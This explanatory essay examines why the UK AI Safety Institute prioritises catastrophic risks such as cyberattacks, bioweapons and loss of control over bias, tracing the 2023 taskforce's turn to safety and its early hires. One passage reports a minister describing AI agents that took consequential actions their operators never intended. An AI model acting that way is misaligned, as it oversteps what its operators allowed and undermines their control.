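# Staff backgrounds and research priorities at the UK AI Safety Institute

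## The institute and five explanations of its priorities

The UK AI Safety Institute is a government research body that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in November 2023 by making the temporary Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both names are shortened to AISI. Until 2026 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced on 22 July 2026 that the government was breaking up DSIT and moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the cabinet. The institute's page on the government website now lists it under the Cabinet Office.

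The institute's staff test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often before companies release them to the public. One such test, or evaluation, might measure how much a model helps a novice plan a cyberattack. Another might check whether a model can copy itself to a different computer without help. Staff also look for ways to make models safer, fund outside researchers to do the same, and report their findings to ministers, allied governments and the companies.

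The institute is not a regulator. The UK government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives it no role in certifying systems as safe and no say in whether companies release them. Three years later, companies still share their models with the institute voluntarily. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list the lack of a legal power of access as one of ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

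The institute's choice of research subjects needs explaining. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Misuse here means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. The work on autonomous systems concerns autonomous capability, a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human help, including copying itself or doing AI research. The institute also does alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Bias is not one of the six domains, although the UK government wrote in 2023 that early evaluations would probably cover "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" under the heading of societal impacts, the institute's label for AI's effects on individuals and society.

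The institute's work on crime covers fraud and child sexual abuse, which already have victims, and its researchers have run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. A preference for future harms over present ones therefore doesn't fully explain its priorities. Its researchers have mostly not studied the harm AI systems do in ordinary use, without criminal misuse or loss of control, as when software sorts job applicants unfairly.

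The choice reflects an older dispute over which AI risks should come first. Some people prioritise catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or loss of human control over AI. They argue that some disasters would be irreversible and that prevention has to start before the dangerous systems exist. Others prioritise present-day harms such as biased decisions, discrimination and misinformation. They respond that these harms are already happening, fall hardest on people with little power, and lose money and attention to dangers that may never arise. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this second position the distraction argument. It also describes doubts in the first camp about whether the proposed remedies for present-day harms are tractable.

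The two camps have also built separate literatures. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared their distinctive vocabularies and found that one camp's concerned algorithmic bias and fairness, while the other's concerned methods for inspecting a model's internal workings. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against any sharp disciplinary boundary between catastrophic harms and other harms. The institute's founding paper took the same side, at least in its stated definition of AI safety, which included psychological, social and economic harms to individuals as well as to nations.

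### Staff backgrounds

The best-known explanation is that the institute studies what its staff already cared about. Critics made this argument before the institute existed. In October 2023 the campaign group The Citizens, in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), blamed the government's interest in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something close to it) on "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) included the group's analysis of the taskforce members' careers and its warning that people with such backgrounds might sideline public safety.

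Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have. Some have concluded that they should reduce catastrophic risk from AI. The movement partly overlaps with the AI safety community, which consists of the researchers, nonprofits and funders who worked on that risk before governments did.

The critics attributed the institute's decisions to staff members' backgrounds without explaining how one led to the other. Backgrounds could have influenced decisions in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

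One possible explanation is who applies. The institute pays less than private companies do, so a machine-learning researcher who takes the job probably has some reason besides money. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led alignment work at DeepMind and a team at OpenAI. He wrote in an AI Security Institute post that he moved partly because he worried that safety was progressing too slowly relative to AI. He added that people often asked him about the move because they were considering something similar. If enough applicants think this way, the staff will lean towards catastrophic risk even when managers recruit with an open mind. The institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, invites people "from a wide range of backgrounds", but that is little evidence of who wants to work there.

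Staff skills could also explain the institute's priorities, even without shared beliefs, because people build the tests they know how to build. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributes much of the AI safety community's success with governments to structured evaluations that yield numbers, and cites the institute's own as an example. By the time it published its research agenda, the institute had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations and a set of 50 tasks on whether a model can replicate itself. The founding paper, by contrast, described AI's effects on society as "diffuse and hard-to-measure". A new team under pressure to show results will tend to choose work that produces them quickly. But this explanation is incomplete, because the founding paper also suggested techniques for finding bias in training data. Part of the subject was therefore measurable from the start, and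 a government that wanted those measurements could have hired people to make them.

Staff can also shape priorities by advising the ministers who set them. Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, was for a time both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to build the institute's programme of work and shaping the government's approach to advanced AI. The influence of advice is easier to see in a later speech. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) traces the warning to his talks with the institute and the heads of AI companies. The institute's directors had already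 briefed him on the risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute published at his request on the day of his warning. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter described current safety methods as having "significant limitations".

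Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts whose knowledge gives them a claim on policy. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) borrows five conditions under which such a network tends to persuade governments: the issue is uncertain and prominent, the experts have access to decision-makers, the policy field is coherent, the process is at an early or technical stage, and the experts are credible and more united than their rivals. Britain in 2023 clearly met some of these conditions, since ministers were worried about AI and had barely begun to make policy on it. That makes influence likely but does not show which way it ran on any particular decision.

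The last route is through the partners and colleagues whom staff bring in. Someone who has to find a contractor, a grant recipient or a new team leader in a hurry will think first of people whose work they know. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which described the AI safety community as close-knit, reliant on trust and reputation, and more influential in policy than its small size would suggest. The ethnography also noted the danger of everyone in such a group thinking alike. If this happened at the institute, the early hires would have far more influence than their number implies.

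In all four routes, staff influence priorities, but the causation could go the other way. Ministers may have settled on catastrophic risk and then hired people who could work on it. Staff would have the same backgrounds in either case, so a close match between careers and research topics cannot show which way the causation goes.

Not everyone who shaped the agenda came from the AI safety community. Nate Burnikell was a civil servant who had worked on the COVID-19 response and on housing Ukrainian refugees, according to the UK government's profile of him. He was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce, later set the institute's research strategy, and is now one of its two directors.

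Careers show what people have learned to do, whom they have worked with and sometimes who funded the work, but they are limited evidence of private beliefs. A researcher may leave an AI company out of alarm, boredom or a wish to live in London, and a lifelong civil servant may worry deeply about human extinction. Irving's account of his own motives is better evidence than his CV, though he wrote it for the public and partly for people he might have wanted to recruit.

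### Ministers, summits, position and evidence

Ministerial direction, the second explanation, covers instructions and public statements of purpose from the prime minister or the technology secretary. Ministers could certainly direct the institute, since it sits inside a government department and the founding paper made its funding for the rest of the decade conditional on a continuing need for the money. But it is hard to tell whether a minister's statement is an instruction or a description of existing work. In *AI Security Institute*, the statement that announced the new name, Peter Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on bias, and also that its priorities were the ones staff had "always focussed on". He may have been giving an order or approving what staff were already doing.

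A third explanation is that the institute's priorities follow from what Britain promised at the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The founding paper matched the institute's scope to the summit's and gave it the job of supporting an international scientific report on advanced AI. Promises to other governments are awkward to drop and can outlast the minister who made them. But Britain hosted the summit and did much to shape its agenda, and The Citizens described the taskforce itself as "at the core of" the event. The summit may therefore have reinforced priorities that someone in London had already chosen.

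The institute's position among other organisations could also lead staff of any background to much the same priorities. Its partners include the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's science laboratory. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because the work needs very sensitive knowledge. That gives a state body a reason to study weapons and cyberattacks and leave universities the work they can do. Kyle also pointed to a separate DSIT programme that covered bias, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and under its founding paper the institute was meant to avoid duplicating existing work.

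Reliance on companies is the third part of that position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe how vulnerable this makes the institute. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the testers regained access only after 17 days. The Straits Times reported the reversal in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This reliance might well lead the institute to prefer tests that companies find useful, such as a search for holes in a model's safeguards before release. The episode shows that the institute depends on companies, but it is not evidence that anyone there dropped a line of research to please one.

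The remaining explanation is that the models changed and the institute responded to the evidence. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in September 2026 that the institute's tests showed the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably finish had been doubling every five months since late 2024. That is roughly a fivefold increase each year, and the newest models were ahead of the trend. He also described AI agents that had taken consequential actions their operators never intended. Such findings would be good reason to study cyberattacks and loss of control.

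There are two problems with relying on this. The trend he cited starts in late 2024, a year after the institute opened, so it can explain why staff kept or expanded a line of work better than why they began it. The institute also produced the measurement itself, and it had a curve for cyber skills because its staff had built cyber tests. Without a comparable effort to measure discrimination, there would be no similar trend that could alarm a minister, however bad the problem was.

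The institute's own account combines several of these explanations. In its research agenda, it attributes changes in the programme to shifts in AI capabilities and risks and to "government and international priorities". It says staff favour risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government body is well placed to address. Cyberattacks and biological weapons clearly meet these criteria. Discrimination by a widely used model could also count as widespread harm, so choosing priorities still required judgement.

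### Four tests

The explanations can all be partly true, and most of the evidence fits more than one of them. Four comparisons help to separate them.

The simplest test is whether the hire or the priority came first. If ministers had committed themselves to a subject before its specialists joined, those specialists did not put it on the agenda, although they may have kept it there. The dates can mislead, because governments announce decisions after making them and experts often give advice before they are hired.

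Turnover among ministers and senior staff offers something closer to an experiment. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and Burnham later became prime minister, while many of the institute's researchers stayed. A priority that continues after ministers or senior staff leave seems less likely to have come from them. But the models were also improving throughout, and a new government may keep an old policy because it agrees with it.

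A third comparison is between the written mandate and the institute's work. Where ministers publicly asked for something and the institute did little of it, as with bias after 2023, their published instructions cannot fully explain its priorities. Staff preferences, missing skills, security partners or a private request from a minister could each explain the gap. The institute says it cannot disclose the full scope of its research, and its agenda leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science, so a count of papers will understate its work on chemical and biological risks.

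Finally, the institute can be compared with similar bodies that have different staff. Ten other countries have set up such bodies, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) compares the earliest. Singapore, for example, gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre. If people with quite different careers chose the same subjects, British recruitment would be a weaker explanation. But these bodies did not choose independently. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, Britain often helped to set them up, so some of the agreement between them may be imitation.

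## April to August 2023: a taskforce for adoption is turned toward safety

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in spring 2023 to help businesses and public services adopt foundation models. These are large general-purpose AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that companies adapt to many different tasks. Ministers gave the taskforce £100 million, and seven weeks later Sunak described that money as spending on AI safety. The taskforce had no research team yet, so this period is a good test of whether the staff chose the focus on safety.

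### The first remit

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, presented the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It has one paragraph on the taskforce, whose job was to build British capability in foundation models and make sure the country benefited from them.

The white paper mentions existential risk elsewhere, in a box about risk assessment. The government was planning a central unit to monitor dangers that no single regulator covered. Its examples of "high impact but low probability" risks were existential risks from artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system about as capable as people at most intellectual work) and AI-related threats to biosecurity. It warned in the next paragraph that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk". It also called alignment research important and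 promised to work with the people doing it. So ministers knew about the AI safety community's worries by March, but they planned to monitor the risk and did not connect the taskforce with it.

Some members of that community were still pleased. In a response published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a researcher on one of its joint programmes called the passage "encouraging" and looked forward to advising the government on the new unit.

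Bias was much more prominent in the white paper. Fairness was one of its five principles for regulating AI, and one of its worked examples involved a fictional recruitment company whose software might discriminate against some applicants. But the government gave that problem to existing regulators, such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission, rather than to the taskforce.

Sunak and Donelan announced the money on 24 April, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. The taskforce would spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and on procurement for public services, with first pilots expected within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capabilities, a term that usually means a country controls a technology itself. They cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth, and they hoped for quicker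 diagnoses in hospitals and more teaching time in schools.

The taskforce's full title included the words "safe AI", and several of its aims mentioned safety. It was to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". Donelan said that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the "safety and reliability" of these systems, and that the taskforce would prioritise this. Someone could fairly argue from this that the taskforce's later focus on safety was not a change of direction.

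But she wanted safety so that the public and businesses would trust the technology enough to adopt it. A hospital needs that kind of safety before it lets software read scans. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon is a different task, and no minister mentioned weapons, extinction or loss of control in the announcement. Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities* described the plan similarly, as funding for Britain to develop generative AI, with safety as one part of the work.

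### From adoption to safety in eight weeks

The first sign of change came on 24 May, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The companies agreed to work with the taskforce, mainly on its original aims of advancing British capability and improving public services. One sentence adds that the taskforce would also advance approaches to AI safety that could inform other countries.

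The best-known public warning came about a week after that meeting, when more than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Hayward, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, 31 May 2023). Sunak had already discussed existential threats with the three chief executives, so the government's interest predated the statement, although people often treat the statement as its start. The statement did make the subject much harder for a government to ignore. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) later described policymakers as "in a state of panic" by the time Sunak announced his summit.

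Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, a week after the warning. In the press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the government mentioned the experts' statement and promised talks on "the most significant risks from AI". The release still described the taskforce as a body to help "build and adopt" safe AI, and did not connect it to the summit.

On 12 June, Sunak (2023) linked the taskforce to AI safety in *PM London Tech Week speech*. He told an audience of technology companies that AI pioneers were warning about dangers including "the most extreme risks of all", then set out a plan in three parts: safety research at home, cooperation abroad, and better public services. He put the taskforce and its £100 million under safety research, and said that with this money Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government." He didn't mention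 the taskforce in the part on public services.

In June, Sunak presented the £100 million as the world's largest public commitment to AI safety, though it was the same money that had been announced in April for infrastructure and procurement. He also announced that the three companies would give early or priority access to their models "for research and safety purposes", which gave the taskforce work that a procurement body would not have needed to do.

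Six days later the government named Ian Hogarth as chair. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, described him as an investor and entrepreneur who had co-written an annual report on AI progress since 2018. The announcements of 24 April and 18 June concern the same body and the same sum, so comparing them shows which aims changed.

| | 24 April 2023 | 18 June 2023 |
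|---|---|---|
| Main task | "Sovereign" capability and broad adoption of safe, reliable models | Safety research as "a key focus" before the summit |
| The £100 million | Infrastructure and public-service procurement | Setting up the taskforce, with no breakdown |
| Public services | First pilots within six months | A general hope, with no pilots |
| Growth | Forecasts for productivity and world GDP | A general benefit, with no forecasts |
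| International role | Setting an example on AI safety | Research to inform shared standards and "guardrails" |
| Access to companies' models | Not mentioned | Early or priority access |

The taskforce still had economic aims in June, but they were no longer specific. Chloe Smith, technology secretary that month (Donelan was back in the post by September), still hoped it would help deliver growth. The pilots, the procurement and the word "sovereign" no longer appeared. The specific promises were now about research, the summit and access to models.

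Officially, the government had reordered the taskforce's aims without abandoning any. Safety research was the focus "in the coming months" because the summit was due in the autumn and ministers wanted results to show there. When the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, the ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) still kept three aims: safety research, British capability and uses for AI in the public sector. BusinessCloud reported that the taskforce would build up its capacity for the second and third once the safety research was under way. The order can matter, because whoever does the urgent work first gets the staff and the companies' attention, and the postponed work then has to compete with an existing team.

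Neither announcement mentions bias or discrimination. The taskforce's published remit had never included present-day harms, although critics sometimes describe the institute's history as a retreat from them. In 2023, safety research displaced a programme to buy and promote AI. This is some evidence that the institute's place in government explains its priorities, because ministers had assigned bias to the regulators before they hired anyone to study frontier models. The explanation is only partial, because ministers could have added biased decisions to the taskforce's work once its subject was safety, and in June they hadn't yet said which risks they had in mind.

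### Who was advising ministers

The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) gives the best evidence on staff. In it, Hogarth recalled that when he arrived in June, the science department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI. He hired the research team over the following weeks, most of it in time for a September announcement.

Sunak had announced the turn to safety before the people who joined from the summer onwards arrived, so they cannot have caused it. The simplest test for separating the explanations is whether the hire or the priority came first, and here the priority did. However, a few people were advising ministers earlier, and any of them could have influenced the change.

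Matt Clifford, the most visible figure, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research. The April announcement named him as adviser to the prime minister and the technology secretary on the taskforce until it had a chair, so he held the job throughout the period in which the taskforce's remit changed. According to TIME's profile of him, he helped design the taskforce in the spring and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies.

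According to that profile, Clifford helped design a taskforce "to lead AI safety research", but that purpose came later. The April plan was mostly about capability and adoption. If he did design the taskforce, he chose that original remit or at least accepted it, so his involvement alone cannot explain the change to safety. He might have changed his mind in May, wanted a safety body all along and waited for ministers to agree, or simply helped ministers do what they had already decided to do.

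Nitarshan Rajkumar was the only researcher. He had worked on AI at Mila, a research institute in Montréal, and was doing a PhD on AI at Cambridge. Hogarth wrote that Donelan had recruited him, that he had paused the PhD to join the department in April, and that he had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety. This is the strongest evidence that an individual specialist shaped policy in these months, but Hogarth worked with Rajkumar and was writing a progress report that also advertised jobs ("We need more Nitarshans!"). Hogarth didn't say which decisions Rajkumar had influenced.

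Rajkumar's dates are a little uncertain. When he left in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he had spent two years advising the department and its predecessor, which would put his start in 2022. He may have had an earlier or part-time role before the full-time job, but that is a guess. If he arrived in April, a specialist joined just before the policy changed. If he was already advising in 2022, he was there while the government wrote a white paper that treated existential risk as low probability, so his influence must have been weaker at first or needed outside events to take effect.

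Rajkumar's work went beyond safety. He helped create the country's supercomputing programme as well as the summit and the institute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. The supercomputing programme was part of the older plan to build national capability, so he is not a clear example of a safety specialist displacing an economic agenda.

Henry de Zoete was the prime minister's adviser on AI. His official biography, the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, dates the post in 10 Downing Street to 2023–2024 and states that he led the country's AI strategy there, including the summit and the founding of the institute. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* dates his departure to July 2024. Neither gives the month he started, so it is unclear whether he was there when Sunak redirected the taskforce. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives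 to top team* (2026) reported that he had returned to government AI work as the institute's director.

He had earlier advised Michael Gove when Gove was education secretary, run the digital side of the Vote Leave campaign for Brexit, and founded a company that helped people save money on their energy bills (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). Although he had once been a party adviser, his Downing Street post was a civil service job.

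Of these three, only Rajkumar was an AI researcher. Clifford and de Zoete were entrepreneurs who knew how government worked, and Clifford also knew the people running the companies. If staff background mattered in these weeks, it was probably through a few well-connected advisers who took the warnings seriously. Critics usually make a stronger claim, that effective altruists or the AI safety community captured the taskforce by filling its posts.

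People outside the government also advised it. The extinction statement's signatories were advising every government at once, and the three chief executives gave their advice in person. Hogarth may well have discussed the taskforce's purpose with ministers before he accepted the chair. On his appointment he said that Sunak had "laid out a bold vision" to expand an under-resourced field. He credited the prime minister with the idea, as new appointees tend to, but he plainly agreed with it.

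Sunak also had his own reasons. He told the London audience that leading on AI "also means leading on AI safety", and that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global safety regulation. The summit announcement presented Brexit as an advantage that let Britain move faster than others. Britain could not outspend the United States on AI, but almost no government was spending much on making it safe, so a prime minister looking for a subject on which a medium-sized country could lead might have chosen safety with little prompting.

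In June, ministers decided that the taskforce would work on safety but did not specify which risks it should study. Their announcement referred only to "the risks surrounding AI". They also gave Hogarth and the taskforce delegated authority to make decisions quickly, copying the body that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. According to a note on Hogarth's conflicts of interest, the taskforce's scope was expected to keep developing. Although recruits could not have chosen safety as the subject, they could still have a large say in which kinds of safety the taskforce studied.

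### Did the emphasis on extreme risk serve the AI companies?

Many critics attributed the change to industry. On 31 October 2023 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy organisation, reposted part of a Guardian article headlined *How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business*. In it, EPIC lawyer Calli Schroeder argued that the government listened disproportionately to technology leaders. As a result, she said, officials had come to see privacy and consumer protection as opposed to innovation, when regulation could serve both.

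The Next Web (2023) reported that other critics thought the apocalyptic scenarios were "dramatically overblown" and that some accused technology bosses of exaggerating the dangers. According to Computer Weekly, a panel of experts at a Royal Society event on 25 October complained that ministers and some developers were drawing attention away from existing harms by talking about existential risk.

The suspicion is reasonable. A company facing complaints about privacy or discrimination has an interest in talking about future superintelligence, because nobody can fine it for a hypothetical disaster. Warning that AI could become enormously powerful is also good publicity for the company's product. If the government believes that only a few companies understand the danger, it will keep asking them for advice.

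Several events from these weeks fit that account. Sunak discussed existential threats with three chief executives on 24 May. A fortnight later, the summit announcement included approving quotations from two of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, alongside news of American companies' investments in Britain. The government imposed no new law on the companies. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* noted, citing the Washington Post, that Sunak had played up existential risk while keeping a light-touch, business-friendly approach. Britain kept to this approach for some time. A later research paper, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, observes that the government responded to ChatGPT with an institute and a summit but refrained from regulating the development of frontier AI.

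The government's light-touch approach to regulation came before its concern about extinction, so that concern cannot have caused it. In March, when the government still treated existential risk as a remote possibility, it had already called specific rules for large language models "premature". The concern might have helped the policy survive by making an institute and a summit look like sufficient action, but that is a less serious criticism and harder to prove.

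The taskforce's first remit, adoption, was more obviously useful to AI companies than its second, safety. In April ministers planned to spend money on foundation models for public services and to encourage their use across the economy. A government that wanted to please the companies could have kept that remit. Instead, the companies ended up promising to let officials examine their models. Hogarth wanted a neutral third party to design the tests so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". He had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. This dealt with the most direct conflict of interest, but not with any influence from friendships or habits of thought.

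The industry was also divided. Ben Brooks, head of policy at the generative AI developer Stability AI, was among the speakers at the Royal Society event who raised the emphasis on frontier risk as an issue. Many scientists also signed the extinction statement, and an argument about company profits does not explain why they did.

Critics can answer that promises of access were voluntary and demanded little of the companies, and that they were worth making if they helped the companies avoid legislation. This seems right, but a policy can suit an industry without the industry having caused it, and nobody in these months produced evidence that the companies had asked for the taskforce's new remit. The companies did have far better information than the government. Ministers who wanted to check a chief executive's account of the dangers in June 2023 could turn to outside academics or to the one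 frontier researcher in the department, and Hogarth spent July and August trying to hire more researchers.

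## September and October 2023: the first researchers and partners

Ian Hogarth had a research team by early September 2023 and described it in progress reports on 7 September and 30 October. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, he wrote that the prime minister had given the taskforce the mission of building "an AI research team that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". As examples of that risk, he wrote that models good at writing software might make cyberattacks easier and that models good at biology might do the same for biological attacks.

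In April, before his appointment, he had written an essay in the Financial Times about companies racing towards "God-like" AI, which he thought could at worst make humanity obsolete or destroy it. But that summer, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he told a journalist that the taskforce would put near-term risks first. He gave the same two examples, cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, and did not mean bias. The taskforce therefore had two of its lasting priorities before it announced any senior researchers, although some of its unnamed researchers had probably joined by then.

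### How Hogarth found researchers

On the day the government announced his appointment, Hogarth posted a call online for any "AI specialist or safety researcher" who wanted to help build the state's expertise. *UK Foundation Model Task Force* (ojorgensen, 2023) reproduced the call on LessWrong, a forum whose members had argued about AI and human extinction for years. Someone also posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title. One LessWrong reader hoped that qualified members would sign up and "try to get a major government interested in x-risk" (existential risk). Another replied that the government already seemed interested, and that the question was whether it would help or make things worse.

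The person who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum had no connection with Hogarth, so the posts show who heard his call but not whom he was trying to reach. Hogarth did expect interest, and told TIME that some researchers had been hoping for a chance to do this kind of public service. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area that autumn, he thanked AI researchers there who had been telling people they knew to join.

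Hogarth (2024) recalled in *AI Safety Institute* that he did the first hiring in July with Nitarshan Rajkumar, who until then had been the department's only frontier AI researcher. The first progress report had praised Rajkumar in more general terms. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, later said that few people deserved more credit than Rajkumar for the growth of the state's AI expertise, according to UKTN.

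The Frontier AI Taskforce couldn't match what companies paid, and Hogarth wrote in its second report that it would "compete on mission" instead. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported that an advertisement for a senior research engineer asked for excellent knowledge of cutting-edge models and for people who cared about the "societal impacts and long-term implications of their work". Someone with the technical skills could have answered it just as readily whether they worried about unfair algorithms or extinction.

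Hogarth named five places where members of the September team had worked. Google DeepMind builds frontier models in London, and Microsoft does its own AI research and was OpenAI's main corporate backer. Redwood Research is a Californian nonprofit that looks for ways to stop AI systems from acting against their operators' intentions. The Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit, had published the statement on extinction risk from AI that spring. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, works on designing AI systems that pursue what people want.

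Three of the five places therefore belong to the AI safety community, but Hogarth didn't say how many researchers had come from each, and one person may have worked at more than one.

### The named researchers

Yarin Gal, the first research director, came from Oxford, where he led a machine-learning group and remained an associate professor. He became known for his work in Bayesian deep learning, which provides methods for estimating the uncertainty in a neural network's answers. That work put him on MIT Technology Review's list of young European innovators in 2019, according to *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce* (Christ Church, Oxford). Bayesian deep learning is useful for making AI reliable, but a researcher could work on it without any particular view about catastrophic risk.

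David Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on deep learning and alignment. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *David Krueger*, he wrote that he had gone into AI because he worried about its effects on society, and about existential risk in particular. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *David Krueger* describes his work as focused on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, and the Center for AI Safety lists him as a signatory of its statement.

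Krueger's task was to help the taskforce define the scope of its research programme before the summit. The government called his role consultative, but in the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023), he described himself as a research director. He had a say in what the taskforce would study, which makes him the most important early recruit for anyone who thinks staff backgrounds set the agenda.

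Krueger already had links to others at the taskforce. He and Rajkumar, who was also at Cambridge, had written a paper with 20 other people. He had also studied under Yoshua Bengio, who joined the taskforce's advisory board. Bengio founded Mila, where Rajkumar had worked. Alignment was a small field in 2023, and most people in it who were qualified for the job would have had some such connection. These links are therefore weak evidence of hiring through acquaintances, which is one way staff could have influenced priorities.

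Jade Leung joined in October from OpenAI, where she led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence. She had specialised in regulation, international agreements and safety protocols for future models, and had written an Oxford doctoral thesis on AI governance. Hogarth announced her arrival without giving her a specific task. Perrigo reported in *Jade Leung* that she went on to recruit staff and oversee tests of whether models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Perrigo also wrote that she left OpenAI to become chief technology officer, but the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* dates that appointment to between February and May 2024, so she probably started in a less senior or less defined role.

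The other October recruit, Rumman Chowdhury, was the only one of the four whose career had centred on present-day harms. At Twitter she had led the machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability team, which examined the company's own algorithms for unfairness. She then co-founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, and helped run a large public event at the DEF CON hacker conference where people tried to make chatbots produce unwanted output. The taskforce asked her to develop its evaluations of societal impacts and its "safety infrastructure". She arrived seven weeks after the taskforce announced Gal and Krueger, and she and Krueger had both left by February 2024.

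Ollie Ilott, the civil servant who ran the taskforce from day to day as its director, came straight from Downing Street, where he had run Rishi Sunak's private office for domestic policy. Before that, he had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. The researchers had a lot of technical freedom, but Ilott would have known what Sunak wanted from the taskforce.

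### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured progress by adding up the years that members of the research team had spent on frontier AI. When he arrived in June, the total was three, all of them Rajkumar's. It passed 50 within eleven weeks and had reached 150 by 30 October. By January 2024 it was 168, and Hogarth was calling it "our core KPI", or key performance indicator.

Hogarth had a reasonable purpose in counting years of experience. He wanted to disprove a claim that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had made in May, that nobody in government understood the technology well enough to get regulation right. Hogarth quoted Schmidt in the first report. It was also easier to count years of experience than to judge the quality of research when hardly any existed yet.

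But most people with that experience had gained it at the few companies that built the best models, or at the safety groups that studied or tested them. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, put the cost of developing such models in the tens of millions of pounds, so only a few well-funded organisations could build them. If Hogarth wanted the total to rise quickly, these companies and safety groups were the obvious places to recruit from.

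None of the three progress reports defines a year of frontier AI experience, and Hogarth seems to have counted generously. He reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024. If they accounted for all 168 years, they averaged a little over seven each and started, on average, around the end of 2016, before the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, appeared in 2017. Rajkumar's three years evidently included research at universities. So the measure didn't require a career at OpenAI or DeepMind, and some work on fairness in machine learning might have counted too.

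Hiring an engineer with five years at DeepMind would add five to the total, while hiring a lawyer with twenty years of discrimination cases would add nothing. Someone who had spent a career running benefits offices would also add nothing, despite knowing a great deal about what happens when software makes a bad decision about a person.

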